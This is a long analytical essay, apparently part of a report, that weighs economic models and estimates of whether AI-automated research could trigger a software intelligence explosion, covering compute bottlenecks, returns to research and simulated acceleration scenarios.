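### Did software gains follow growth in compute?

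Sceptics also appeal to history. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that, of the software fields they considered, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, both at about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that compute for experiments mattered for the progress. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) adds that most important innovations seem to need experiment compute to discover and seem to work only at large scale. He sees no reason to expect anything like the current rate of software progress if compute stops growing.

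Forethought is more optimistic overall but raises a related worry. Each jump in compute may have opened up a new set of easy discoveries, because nobody had yet tried to develop methods for models of that size. With fixed hardware, researchers would have to keep working through the same set.

However, the match between the growth rates is weak evidence. Staff and investment grew over the same years, and companies may have bought more chips because methods improved. The rates also don't match if software improved tenfold a year, as Anson Ho now guesses. Erdil and Barnett accept that the match can't show how far labour could replace compute.

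Researchers look to other industries for estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution. Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Erdil and Barnett say that a value this low would end a software singularity before efficiency had risen tenfold.

Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He converts estimates of σ into a maximum speed, the factor by which software progress could speed up if labour became unlimited while compute stayed fixed. His calculation gives labour and compute equal weight. The last column below repeats it with a weight of two-thirds on compute, roughly its share of OpenAI's research costs.

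| σ | Maximum speed, equal weights | Maximum speed, two-thirds weight on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 1.5× |
| 0.71 | 6× | 2.8× |
| 0.83 | 32× | 7.6× |
| 0.87 | 102× | 15× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× | 58× |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible, given what unlimited and brilliant researchers could do, and doubts anything below 30. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, higher than nearly all the estimates from the wider economy. But this conclusion depends on his judgement of the maximum speed, which he formed partly by talking to AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum instead. It also depends on the weights, since with two-thirds of the weight on compute, a maximum of 30 would require a σ of about 0.89.

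His reasons for distrusting the manufacturing figure are more persuasive. Economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while automated research would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually redesign their work around the input they have most of. AI researchers can also run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. These reasons make 0.7 a poor guide to AI research, but they do not provide a better estimate.

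### Making experiments cheaper

Better software reduces the compute needed for experiments and for running AI researchers. In Forethought's example, if a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run GPT-3-sized experiments. A fixed stock of chips would support more and more such experiments as software improved.

Suppose software efficiency *A* multiplies the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers equally. Whatever the value of σ, doubling both inputs of the CES function doubles its output, so research input grows in proportion to *A* and the threshold for acceleration goes back to *r* = 1.

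If the compute needed for an experiment falls more slowly than the compute needed to run an AI researcher, σ matters again. Suppose the number of experiments grows as *A*^*m*, with *m* between 0 and 1. When σ is below 1, experiments eventually become the scarcer input, and progress accelerates only if *m* × r is above 1. If *m* is 0.5, for instance, r must exceed 2.

If only near-frontier experiments are informative, *m* is 0 and this reply fails. A better method reduces the compute needed for the test run and the largest training run by the same proportion. If developers then use the freed compute to train a more capable model, a fixed stock of chips can run only as many near-frontier tests as before.

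A company could avoid this by pausing its attempts to train more capable models and looking for ways to build and run its current one with less compute. Experiments at that level of capability would need less and less compute, and the company could run more and more copies of equally able AI researchers. But those researchers would not get smarter during the pause, and the company would still have to test its methods at a larger scale before it next tried to raise capability.

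Cheaper experiments also affect Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate, which measures the price of compute per arithmetic operation. If experiments need fewer operations each year, their price has fallen faster than the price of compute, so firms have responded less strongly to falling prices than the estimate implies. If wages are flat, compute prices fall 30% a year and training efficiency triples each year, the baseline σ of 2.58 becomes about 1.4. That is still above 1, but much closer to the range where compute becomes a bottleneck.

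### Does an informative experiment have to be near the frontier?

Forethought argues that if the number of near-frontier experiments limited software progress, that progress should have slowed over the past ten years. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute during that time, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, but software progress did not slow.

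This is a good argument against a σ near zero, where fewer experiments must mean less progress no matter how many researchers a company hires. It is weaker against a σ of 0.7, because a growing staff could have made up for a modest fall in experiments. Measured software progress also includes gains that grew only because training runs got larger, so discovery could have slowed without anyone noticing.

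Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies that the meaning of a "small" experiment has changed. Leading companies now run tests on dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago. He suspects that tests of this size can reveal which ideas will work at the frontier. But in replying this way, he gives up the claim that tests must keep pace with the largest run. If an informative test needs a certain amount of compute, however large the largest run is, a company with enough chips could still run it after its stock stopped growing, and better software might reduce the compute it needs.

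Josephson's main evidence is that the most valuable methods depend on compute. His team at the University of Chicago trained a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters and found that three methods known to work at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, brought no training gain at this size. From published work, he credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, and he attributes perhaps 99% of all historical gains to compute-dependent methods. But the team trained models of only one size, so its classification of methods as compute-dependent or not relies heavily on the literature.

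Small experiments can sometimes reveal that a method's benefits grow with scale. In the comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations, as Epoch AI notes, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A current AI chip can do the smaller of those runs in seconds. These two small tests would have shown that the transformer was better and that its lead grew with scale. Gundlach's team had the benefit of hindsight, since they tested a mature design already known to work. Even so, the transformer, the largest known gain in language modelling, is a poor example of an idea that only near-frontier experiments can reveal, and reasoning training is a better one.

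### Extrapolating and choosing well

Researchers can also run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, and Forethought suggests that AI researchers might learn to skip most large experiments this way. However, it is easier to predict how an established recipe will behave at a larger size than whether a new one will overtake it.

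Whitfill and Wu's model represents extrapolation from smaller experiments as a factor *x*. If a run with a thousandth of frontier compute is as informative as a full one, *x* is 1,000 and the company can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. A constant *x* doesn't affect whether progress accelerates, because companies already benefit from it, so AI researchers would have to keep increasing it. Raising *x* from 1,000 to 10,000 would have the same effect as a tenfold increase in experiment compute, but only once. If only near-frontier experiments are informative, *x* can't rise much above 1.

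Choosing better experiments is the only reply to the compute objection that still works when experiments must be large. Forethought expects capable AI researchers to remove bugs before a run starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and learn more from each result. It cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its median. The median answer was six times faster. Estimates of σ from headcounts leave out this effect because they treat all workers as equally able.

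But the gains from choosing tests better are limited too. Suppose a company has enough compute for 50 near-frontier tests a year and one in ten yields a real improvement. Perfect judgement would raise the number from five to 50. Any further acceleration would have to come from larger improvements, which get harder to find as the software gets better.

Some research may avoid the problem because it needs little compute per experiment. Forethought's examples include prompting, fine-tuning and the scaffolding around a model. Ho suggests that better training environments for reinforcement learning might be enough for a software singularity, although he warns that improvements in data could depend on scale too. Josephson did not test any of these. A company short of compute would move its researchers to whichever kind of work suffered least, so using an average σ for today's research may underestimate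 what the company could still achieve.

The forecasters differ less in their probabilities than in their arguments. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, despite any bottleneck. Ho gives about a 15% chance of software progress of that size in a year. Erdil gives about a 10% chance of a weaker event, in which algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster for at least a few months within the next decade while compute stocks no more than double. His estimate also accounts for the possibility that nobody automates AI research in that time.

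### Evidence that would separate the two cases

An AI company that has tested hundreds of ideas at several sizes could check its records to see how well results at a thousandth of frontier compute predicted results at a tenth. Small experiments would be enough for most purposes if the ranking of ideas stayed much the same, but near-frontier runs would be the scarce input if good and bad ideas often changed places. The records would be incomplete, because ideas that fail a small test rarely get a large one. To find out what it had missed, the company would have to run large tests on a random sample of the failures.

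Actual figures for research compute would also be better than Whitfill and Wu's fixed third, and would show whether companies ran fewer near-frontier experiments per researcher as each experiment became more expensive. If the number per researcher halved whenever the price of an experiment doubled relative to wages, σ would be 1.

How companies divide their chips between experiments and AI researchers would be another clue. As better software reduces the compute needed to run each AI researcher, a cost-minimising company would give AI researchers a growing share of its chips if σ were above 1. If σ were below 1, the company would move chips towards experiments, because it would already have more AI researchers than it could supply with experiments. This test assumes that the compute needed for each experiment doesn't fall at the same rate, and it would work only once AI systems did most of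 the research.

A randomised trial like the one Ho and Whitfill propose could vary the maximum size of a team's experiments instead of its total compute. Some teams could run experiments of any size, and others only small ones. The organisers would then test each team's best method in a full-sized training run. If the restricted teams' methods did about as well, researchers with a fixed stock of chips could rely on small experiments that need less and less compute. If those methods did much worse, the number of large runs would limit progress however many AI researchers the company had.

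## Would automated research sustain its own acceleration?

If experiments don't limit progress, a software singularity depends on whether automated researchers add to the research effort faster than improvements get harder to find. Tadepalli's long-run estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues calculate that the feedback is currently too weak, though it seems to be getting stronger. Both results depend heavily on how fast software has been improving, which nobody has measured well.

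### Three rounds of the loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, start their argument at the point where AI research is fully automated. From then on, every gain in inference efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who look for the next gain. Forethought also counts improvements in the AI researchers' ability, treating one as a doubling of software if it adds as much useful thinking as a doubling of efficiency would.

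Chan and colleagues estimate that the automated research workforce would become 100 times larger within months or years, even if efficiency gains continued at today's pace. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

Suppose the AI systems do as much work as 1,000 researchers and their first doubling of efficiency takes a month, or 1,000 researcher-months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, which is 2.7 times as much if r is 0.7 and 1.7 times if r is 1.3. The workforce doubles each time efficiency doubles.

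| Round | AI researchers | Researcher-months needed if r is 0.7 | Time | Researcher-months needed if r is 1.3 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 month | 1,000 | 1 month |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,690 | 1.35 months | 1,700 | 0.85 months |
| 3 | 4,000 | 7,250 | 1.8 months | 2,900 | 0.73 months |

After three rounds the software is eight times as efficient in both cases, which takes 4.2 months if r is 0.7 and 2.6 months if r is 1.3. An outside observer with noisy data might not be able to tell which case it was. The difference becomes obvious later, since the tenth doubling takes more than 14 months in the first case and about a week in the second. Duplicated work, which the table ignores, would make both the slowdown and the acceleration more gradual.

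If r stayed at 1.3, the rounds would get shorter so fast that infinitely many would fit into seven months. Forethought expects r to fall long before that, because there must be some limit to what software can do on a fixed stock of chips, and r is zero at the limit. It sees no reason for the limit to be just above the level of the first AI systems that can replace human researchers, since people are probably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science and not the most intelligent possible.

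The values in both columns of the table fall within Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 for r on fixed hardware. Forethought concludes that a software singularity is "at least decently likely" if nobody acts to prevent one. That seems a fair reading of its upper estimates, but its range is just as compatible with a slowdown.

### How short can a round get?

This kind of acceleration requires every step of a round to get faster, including training new models. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can now take three months or more. If each round required training a new model from scratch, no round could be shorter than its training run, however many AI researchers there were.

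Forethought replies that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could cut a two-month run to 20 days and leave a tenfold gain for making the model more capable. The threefold gain used to shorten the run would not improve the model. AI researchers could also skip pretraining and keep improving the same model through post-training or better scaffolding. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

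Ord calls the time it takes to go round the loop once the generation time. He shows that progress can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, no matter how large the improvements become. But progress can still accelerate with a fixed generation time. Suppose each round takes three months and the gains are twofold, fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold. After a year, the software is 1,024 times as efficient, and the growth rate is still rising. A minimum training time would therefore not rule out a dangerous or very useful acceleration.

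Ord also points out that a model in which only efficiency improves describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers modelled in the table become more numerous but no smarter. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent when that would help more.

### While people still do some of the research

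Forethought's example starts when people have nothing left to do. Tadepalli asks whether progress can accelerate while people still do some of the research tasks. His model, in a preprint of October 2026, has two ways for AI progress to speed up research:

- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all.
- Efficiency is how much work on those tasks the systems produce per unit of inference compute.

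These definitions differ slightly from the everyday meanings. If a new model writes better code than the last one at the same cost, Tadepalli counts that as efficiency. Capability rises only when AI takes over a task it couldn't do before.

Suppose that a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI systems with the labour of 10,000 researchers. The AI systems can do half of the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, which keeps the arithmetic simple. If *X* is AI labour, *L* is human labour and α is the share of tasks that AI can do, research output in the model is

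1 / (α²/*X* + (1 − α)²/*L*)

| AI labour | Share of tasks AI can do | Research output (in researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 3,640 |
| 10 million | 50% | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 10,990 |
| 10 million | 90% | 99,200 |

Making the AI systems a thousand times as efficient raises research output by only 10%. The AI systems finish their half of the tasks almost instantly, and then the company waits for its people to finish the other half. No amount of AI labour could raise output above 4,000. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

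Raising capability alone works better at first, because people can concentrate on the tenth of the tasks that still need them. Output triples, but after that it can rise almost no further. The AI systems still supply the labour of only 10,000 researchers, now spread over 90% of the tasks instead of 50%. Even if they could do every task, the company would have the labour of only 11,000 researchers. With a workforce of fixed size, progress would keep slowing.

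With both changes together, output rises 27-fold.

### The two conditions

Tadepalli adds these effects to the Jones model. Let *A* be the level of AI technology. When *A* rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η (eta) per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ (mu) per cent. As before, β measures how much harder the next improvement becomes, and λ is the duplication penalty. In the long run, progress sustains its own acceleration only if both of these ratios are above 1:

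efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

The efficiency return is the same r as before, applied to inference efficiency. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling on research doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The ceiling is the most research the company could produce with unlimited AI labour. In the example, the ceiling was 4,000 with half the tasks automated and would be 100,000 with 90% automated. The term 1 − σ reflects how quickly the ceiling rises as the human share shrinks.

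Whether the acceleration lasts depends on the lower of the two returns, so a high return in one can't make up for a low return in the other. If the efficiency return were 0.8, progress would eventually slow down even if the capability return were 10.

In the model, progress can also accelerate without full automation. People always keep some share of the tasks, but that share has to keep shrinking fast enough. This makes the question easier to study now, because the answer depends on the speed of automation, which researchers can try to measure, instead of on a future event.

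### Measuring how fast AI takes over tasks

Nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its research and development work into 378 categories and rated how automated each one is, but Tadepalli could not use the ratings because the company released only overall percentages.

He uses METR's time horizon instead. He assumes a model can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. He also assumes the share of working hours people spend on tasks longer than *T* falls in proportion to *T*^(−k), a pattern called a Pareto tail. A higher k means less of the work is in very long tasks. With his central value of 1.31 for k, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work.

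The whole calculation needs six inputs:

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency at fixed performance (log points a year) | 92 | 42–202 |
| Growth in research labour (log points a year) | 86 | 64–115 |
| Growth in time horizon (log points a year) | 193 | 157–236 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Tail of the task lengths (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
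| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The efficiency return is the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in research labour, 92/86, or 1.07. For the capability return, Tadepalli multiplies the growth in time horizon by software's share of it and by k, which gives the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks. He divides that by the growth in research labour times 1 − σ:

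(193 × 0.46 × 1.31) / (86 × 0.39) ≈ 3.5

With his own figure of 3.45, each doubling of cumulative research would shrink the human share of tasks by a factor of about 2.5 and raise the ceiling on research about 11-fold.

The capability return looks comfortably high, but its inputs are weak. The estimate of k comes from only 15 METR tasks that take people more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to tasks longer than one hour gives a k of 0.52, so each doubling of the horizon would automate only 30% of the remaining work. The capability return would then be about 1.4.

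The main problem, which a better fit would not solve, is that METR designed its tasks to test AI systems rather than sampling them from AI researchers' work. The tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. Choosing which of two experiments to run might take an expert ten minutes and still be beyond a model that can do a full day of software work. If much of AI research consists of such decisions, the human share of tasks will shrink more slowly than we would predict from the time horizon.

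The efficiency return is so close to 1 that smaller, reasonable choices can put it on either side. Tadepalli's figure of 92 log points is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the fall in inference prices on GPQA Diamond (117 log points), and a sixth each to pretraining of language models (99), computer vision (92) and the scale-invariant gains found by Gundlach and colleagues (9). Leaving out the last estimate, which is far below the others, would raise the average to 108 log points and the efficiency return to 1.26. Counting experiment compute as a research input, as Ho and Whitfill do, would raise the growth in research input to 115 log points and lower the return to 0.80.

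### What does the figure of 49% mean?

To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli ran a Monte Carlo simulation. He drew random values for all six inputs 200,000 times and calculated both returns each time.

| Return | Central inputs | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
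| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The median capability return is well below the 3.45 he gets from his central inputs because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their central values than above them. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Only the capability return was above 1 in another 37%, only the efficiency return was in 7%, and neither was in the remaining 7%.

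The 49% is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, and he says it is not the probability of a software singularity. Other defensible distributions would give other shares. Without the scale-invariant estimate, for instance, the share of draws with a high enough efficiency return would have risen from 56% to about 70%. The figure also assumes that the model is right and that past growth rates will hold, while a probability would have to allow for the chance that they won't.

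Tadepalli thinks the more robust result is that efficiency, not capability, is the likely bottleneck. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. This result is more robust because it doesn't depend on whether the returns are above or below 1, but it does depend on the time-horizon method, so it would be less reliable if METR's tasks were a poor guide to research.

He also calculated how much each input contributes to the uncertainty about whether both returns are above 1. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove, on average, 45% of the variance in that result across draws. Knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%, and the rest depends on how efficiency combines with them. Both returns were above 1 in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Anson Ho's guess of a tenfold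 annual gain in training efficiency, or 230 log points, is above the top of Tadepalli's range, although it measures a different kind of efficiency.

The 45% reflects only the uncertainty included in the model. The model assigns all its compute to running AI researchers and none to experiments or training, so it can't represent a company whose AI researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Uncertainty about experiments could easily matter as much as uncertainty about efficiency, and the simulation would not show it. Tadepalli describes the paper as a theory of what AI labour can contribute, not a full account of compute.

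Other omissions could make the model underestimate the acceleration. It treats an AI researcher with far better judgement than any person only as a more efficient worker at the tasks it does, although such a researcher might change the course of the research. The model also does not apply once AI can do every task, which some forecasters expect to happen within a few years.

### Multiplying along a chain

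Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) allow for more routes by which AI progress can feed back into research. They describe each link in a route by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a route gives that route's effect, and adding the effects of separate routes gives the total.

In their baseline model, better algorithms affect the pace of further improvement through two routes. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps with research. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

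direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research progress) > 1

Suppose that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.5%, and that a 1% increase in capability speeds up research progress by 0.8%. This chain contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the direct effect is 0.3, the total is 0.7 and the growth rate falls over time. Doubling either link would raise the total to 1.1, enough for growth to accelerate. If either link is zero, the chain contributes nothing.

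Forethought's three rounds are a special case in which no work is duplicated. A 1% gain in efficiency supplies 1% more AI labour, which produces 1% more progress, so this chain contributes exactly 1. The direct effect is 0.23 if r is 1.3. If r is 0.7, it is −0.43, because improvements then get harder to find much faster. Adding the two gives totals of 1.23 and 0.57.

Links can weaken as progress continues, because people, experiment compute, inference compute, training compute or data could each run short. Cunningham and colleagues therefore apply the condition to one moment at a time, since an acceleration that sustains itself today may not do so next year.

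They give a simple example of such a "growth spurt". Training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can help improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5. Researchers would see very rapid progress on one process, but training as a whole would never become more than twice as efficient. Some parts of the work also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

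### Narrow and broad gains

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability has to improve for the feedback loop to continue. AI systems could keep getting better at making training more efficient while their ability to run a business or a biology laboratory improved slowly, perhaps because training data for those jobs is scarce.

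Cunningham and colleagues think that a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Its effects would be largest where a computer can easily check the answer, as in software, games and mathematics. This is plausible, since AI systems can also practise in these areas without waiting for people. But narrow progress could lead to broader progress. For example, a system built to optimise benchmarks might find a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help in almost every area.

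In an appendix, they add a chain that runs through inference efficiency. More capable AI systems find ways to run models with less compute, which provides more AI labour for all kinds of research. Because the contributions of the chains are summed, this one could raise the total above 1 when the others fall short. They doubt that it does so now, since the agents in METR's NanoGPT experiment gained less and less as they spent more on inference and experiments. If extra AI labour soon stops helping, Tadepalli's efficiency return is also too high, because it assumes that duplication reduces the value of AI labour no more than it did for human labour in the past.

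### Is the loop strong enough now?

For a rough check on the present, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition into three numbers that must multiply to more than 1.

The first is the return to research, which they estimate with the same shortcut used for r. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1.

The effect of algorithms on capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of existing models rise by about 6.5 points when training compute rises by a factor of 2.72 (one unit in natural logarithms). If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, raising algorithmic efficiency by that factor also adds about 6.5 points.

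The last number is how much one more point on the index adds to research effort. Nobody has measured it directly, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.154 equals 1, each point must raise research effort by about 15% to break even. One more point takes about 15% better algorithms, which take about 15% more research, so the improved AI has to add at least that much research effort.

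They then estimate how much AI has actually raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026 alongside its model Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain in research productivity over those 16 points.

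The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the engineers overestimated their gains, and the engineers' labour is only part of the research effort. If labour counts for a third of that effort, about its share of OpenAI's research costs in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only 3% per point. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4- to twofold, which would be 2–4% per point even without adjusting for labour's share.

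The threshold may also be too high. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. If they improve tenfold while research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point. The engineers' fourfold gain would then be enough. So the conclusion that the loop is currently too weak depends partly on the rate of software progress, which is poorly measured and is also what most affects Tadepalli's results. The conclusion still seems more likely than not, because overturning it would require both a high estimate of software progress and a generous reading of the survey.

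An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, AI added 17% per point over those eight, which is above even the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues likewise judge that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

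Another of their formulas estimates how far there is to go by multiplying the share of the research budget that a company spends on running AI researchers by the extra AI labour that one index point is worth. Older estimates suggest that one point is equivalent to 15–30% more inference compute. At 30%, a company would reach the threshold only if it spent about half of its research budget this way. At 15%, even the entire budget would not be quite enough. These estimates combine two studies of different models and tasks, so they could be far off for current systems. No company has published its spending share.

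### Why the two calibrations differ

Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli put the return to research at similar values, 1 and 1.07. Their disagreement comes from how much research a better AI system adds. On the most generous reading of Anthropic's survey, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency now leads to about 0.56% more research effort (6.5 × 0.087). In Tadepalli's long run, where AI systems do nearly all the research, the same gain leads to 1% more.

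Doubling the efficiency of AI systems adds proportionally more to total research labour when AI does a larger share of it. Suppose 1,000 people work with AI systems that can do any of the tasks and add the labour of 100 more people. Doubling the systems' efficiency raises the total from 1,100 to 1,200, or 9%. If the systems added the labour of 100,000 people, the same doubling would raise the total by 99%. Tadepalli's conditions could therefore both hold today without any visible acceleration, and we can't tell from them when acceleration would begin.

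Cunningham and colleagues use a direct but unreliable report of what AI does for researchers now, which can't be used to predict how that effect will change. Tadepalli's model predicts the change, but only by assuming that AI takes over research tasks in order of length and that the past trend in time horizons continues.

A company could measure the present effect much better than a survey can. Opus 4.8 is one index point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so the calibration implies that Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model raised the company's research productivity by 15%. Anthropic could have tested this by giving the new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others. Measuring research productivity precisely enough to detect a 15% difference would be hard, since a team may go for months without an important result and then have two in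 a week.

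## How fast and how far could software progress go?

An r above 1 means that progress will accelerate once AI systems do all the research. It doesn't determine how fast progress will be or how much the software will improve before the acceleration ends. A simulation by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten. The 60% figure depends mostly on a guess about how much full automation would initially speed up research. The 20% figure also depends on how far AI software is from its limits, which is even harder to estimate.

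### What r leaves open

Suppose two companies automate their AI research. Both have an r of 1.3, and their AI researchers never duplicate each other's work. The first company takes a month to double the efficiency of its software, and the second takes a year. Each later doubling takes about 85% as long as the one before. The first company reaches a thousandfold gain in a little over five months, and the second takes more than five years.

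Duplicated work would make both accelerations more gradual. And if the software could become at most eight times as efficient, both companies would stop after three doublings, whatever their initial r.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

The simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts when an AI company replaces every researcher with 30 equally able AI copies that think 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold, while the company's stock of chips stays the same.

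Davidson and Houlden put the doubling time for software before automation at three months. They start from Epoch AI's estimate of eight or nine months for training efficiency and shorten it to six to allow for post-training. They then halve it to three because they measure software by the number of extra AI researchers an improvement would be worth, and they think a more capable model is worth more than additional copies of the old one.

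The simulation then repeats a short calculation:

1. Divide the three-month doubling time by the initial speed-up from automation. With the median speed-up of eight, the first doubling takes about 11 days.
2. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(*p*(1/r − 1)) to get the length of the next doubling. Here *p* is the duplication penalty multiplied by the weight of labour in research, and its central value is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3.
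3. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when the software reaches its limit.
4. Go back to the second step.

If *p* is 0.3 and *r* is at its median of 1.2, the second doubling takes only 3% less time than the first. It takes 14% less if *r* is 3.6, the top of the range, and 37% more if *r* is 0.4, the bottom of the range.

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2–32× | 8× |
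| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 |
| Further gain in training efficiency before the limit | 10⁶–10¹⁶ | 10¹¹ |

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes mainly from asking researchers. In one survey, five people with experience at AI companies guessed how much 30 fast copies of every employee would speed up overall AI progress. Their average answer was fivefold, which Davidson and Houlden convert to tenfold for software. When the same people estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, their answers implied 28-fold. A third estimate, based on how much researchers thought they would slow down with less compute, gave 21-fold, and a simple economic model gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems will probably have made some of the easier improvements before full automation.

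For r, they start with Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find methods for ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
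| Returns fall as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The range runs from a third of the final value to three times that value. Almost every adjustment relies on judgement, and the first may be too large. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson calculated that, under his median values, a tenfold rise in effective compute makes AI researchers' progress four times as fast. A calculation based on a separate survey gave 2.2 times. Davidson accepted that he might have given too much weight to improvements in ability.

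### Years of progress in a year

To make the results easier to interpret, Davidson and Houlden convert software progress into years of recent AI progress. They assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from growing compute. Software alone would therefore have taken two years to produce one year of overall progress, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress.

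| Overall progress | Chance of fitting it into a year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 56% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 17% | 12% |

They round these figures to 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. For comparison, about three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is roughly a thousandfold increase.

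The annual figures follow almost entirely from the range chosen for the initial speed-up. If software progress jumped to a new pace after automation and stayed there, fitting three years of overall progress into one would take a sixfold jump, and fitting in ten would take a twentyfold jump. The simulation draws the speed-up from a distribution that is even on a logarithmic scale between 2 and 32. In that distribution, 60% of the draws are above six and 17% are above 20, nearly the same as the simulated results of 56% and 17%. Over a year, the draws in which progress accelerates roughly cancel out the ones in which it slows.

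Acceleration matters more for the four-month figures. At a constant pace, only 21% of draws would fit three years of progress into four months and none would fit ten, compared with 41% and 12% in the simulation. Progress this fast requires r to be high and stay high for long enough. In the median case, r falls below 1 after about a 70-fold gain in training efficiency, and the pace of progress has risen by less than a third by then. The median case is therefore a large, sudden speed-up followed by a gradual slowdown.

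The conversion adds further uncertainty because Tadepalli's estimates of software's share of recent progress range from 31% to 71%. At 31%, a year of overall progress would equal 3.2 years of software progress, and the constant-pace calculation would give a 43% chance of fitting three years of progress into one. At 71%, the chance would be 73%.

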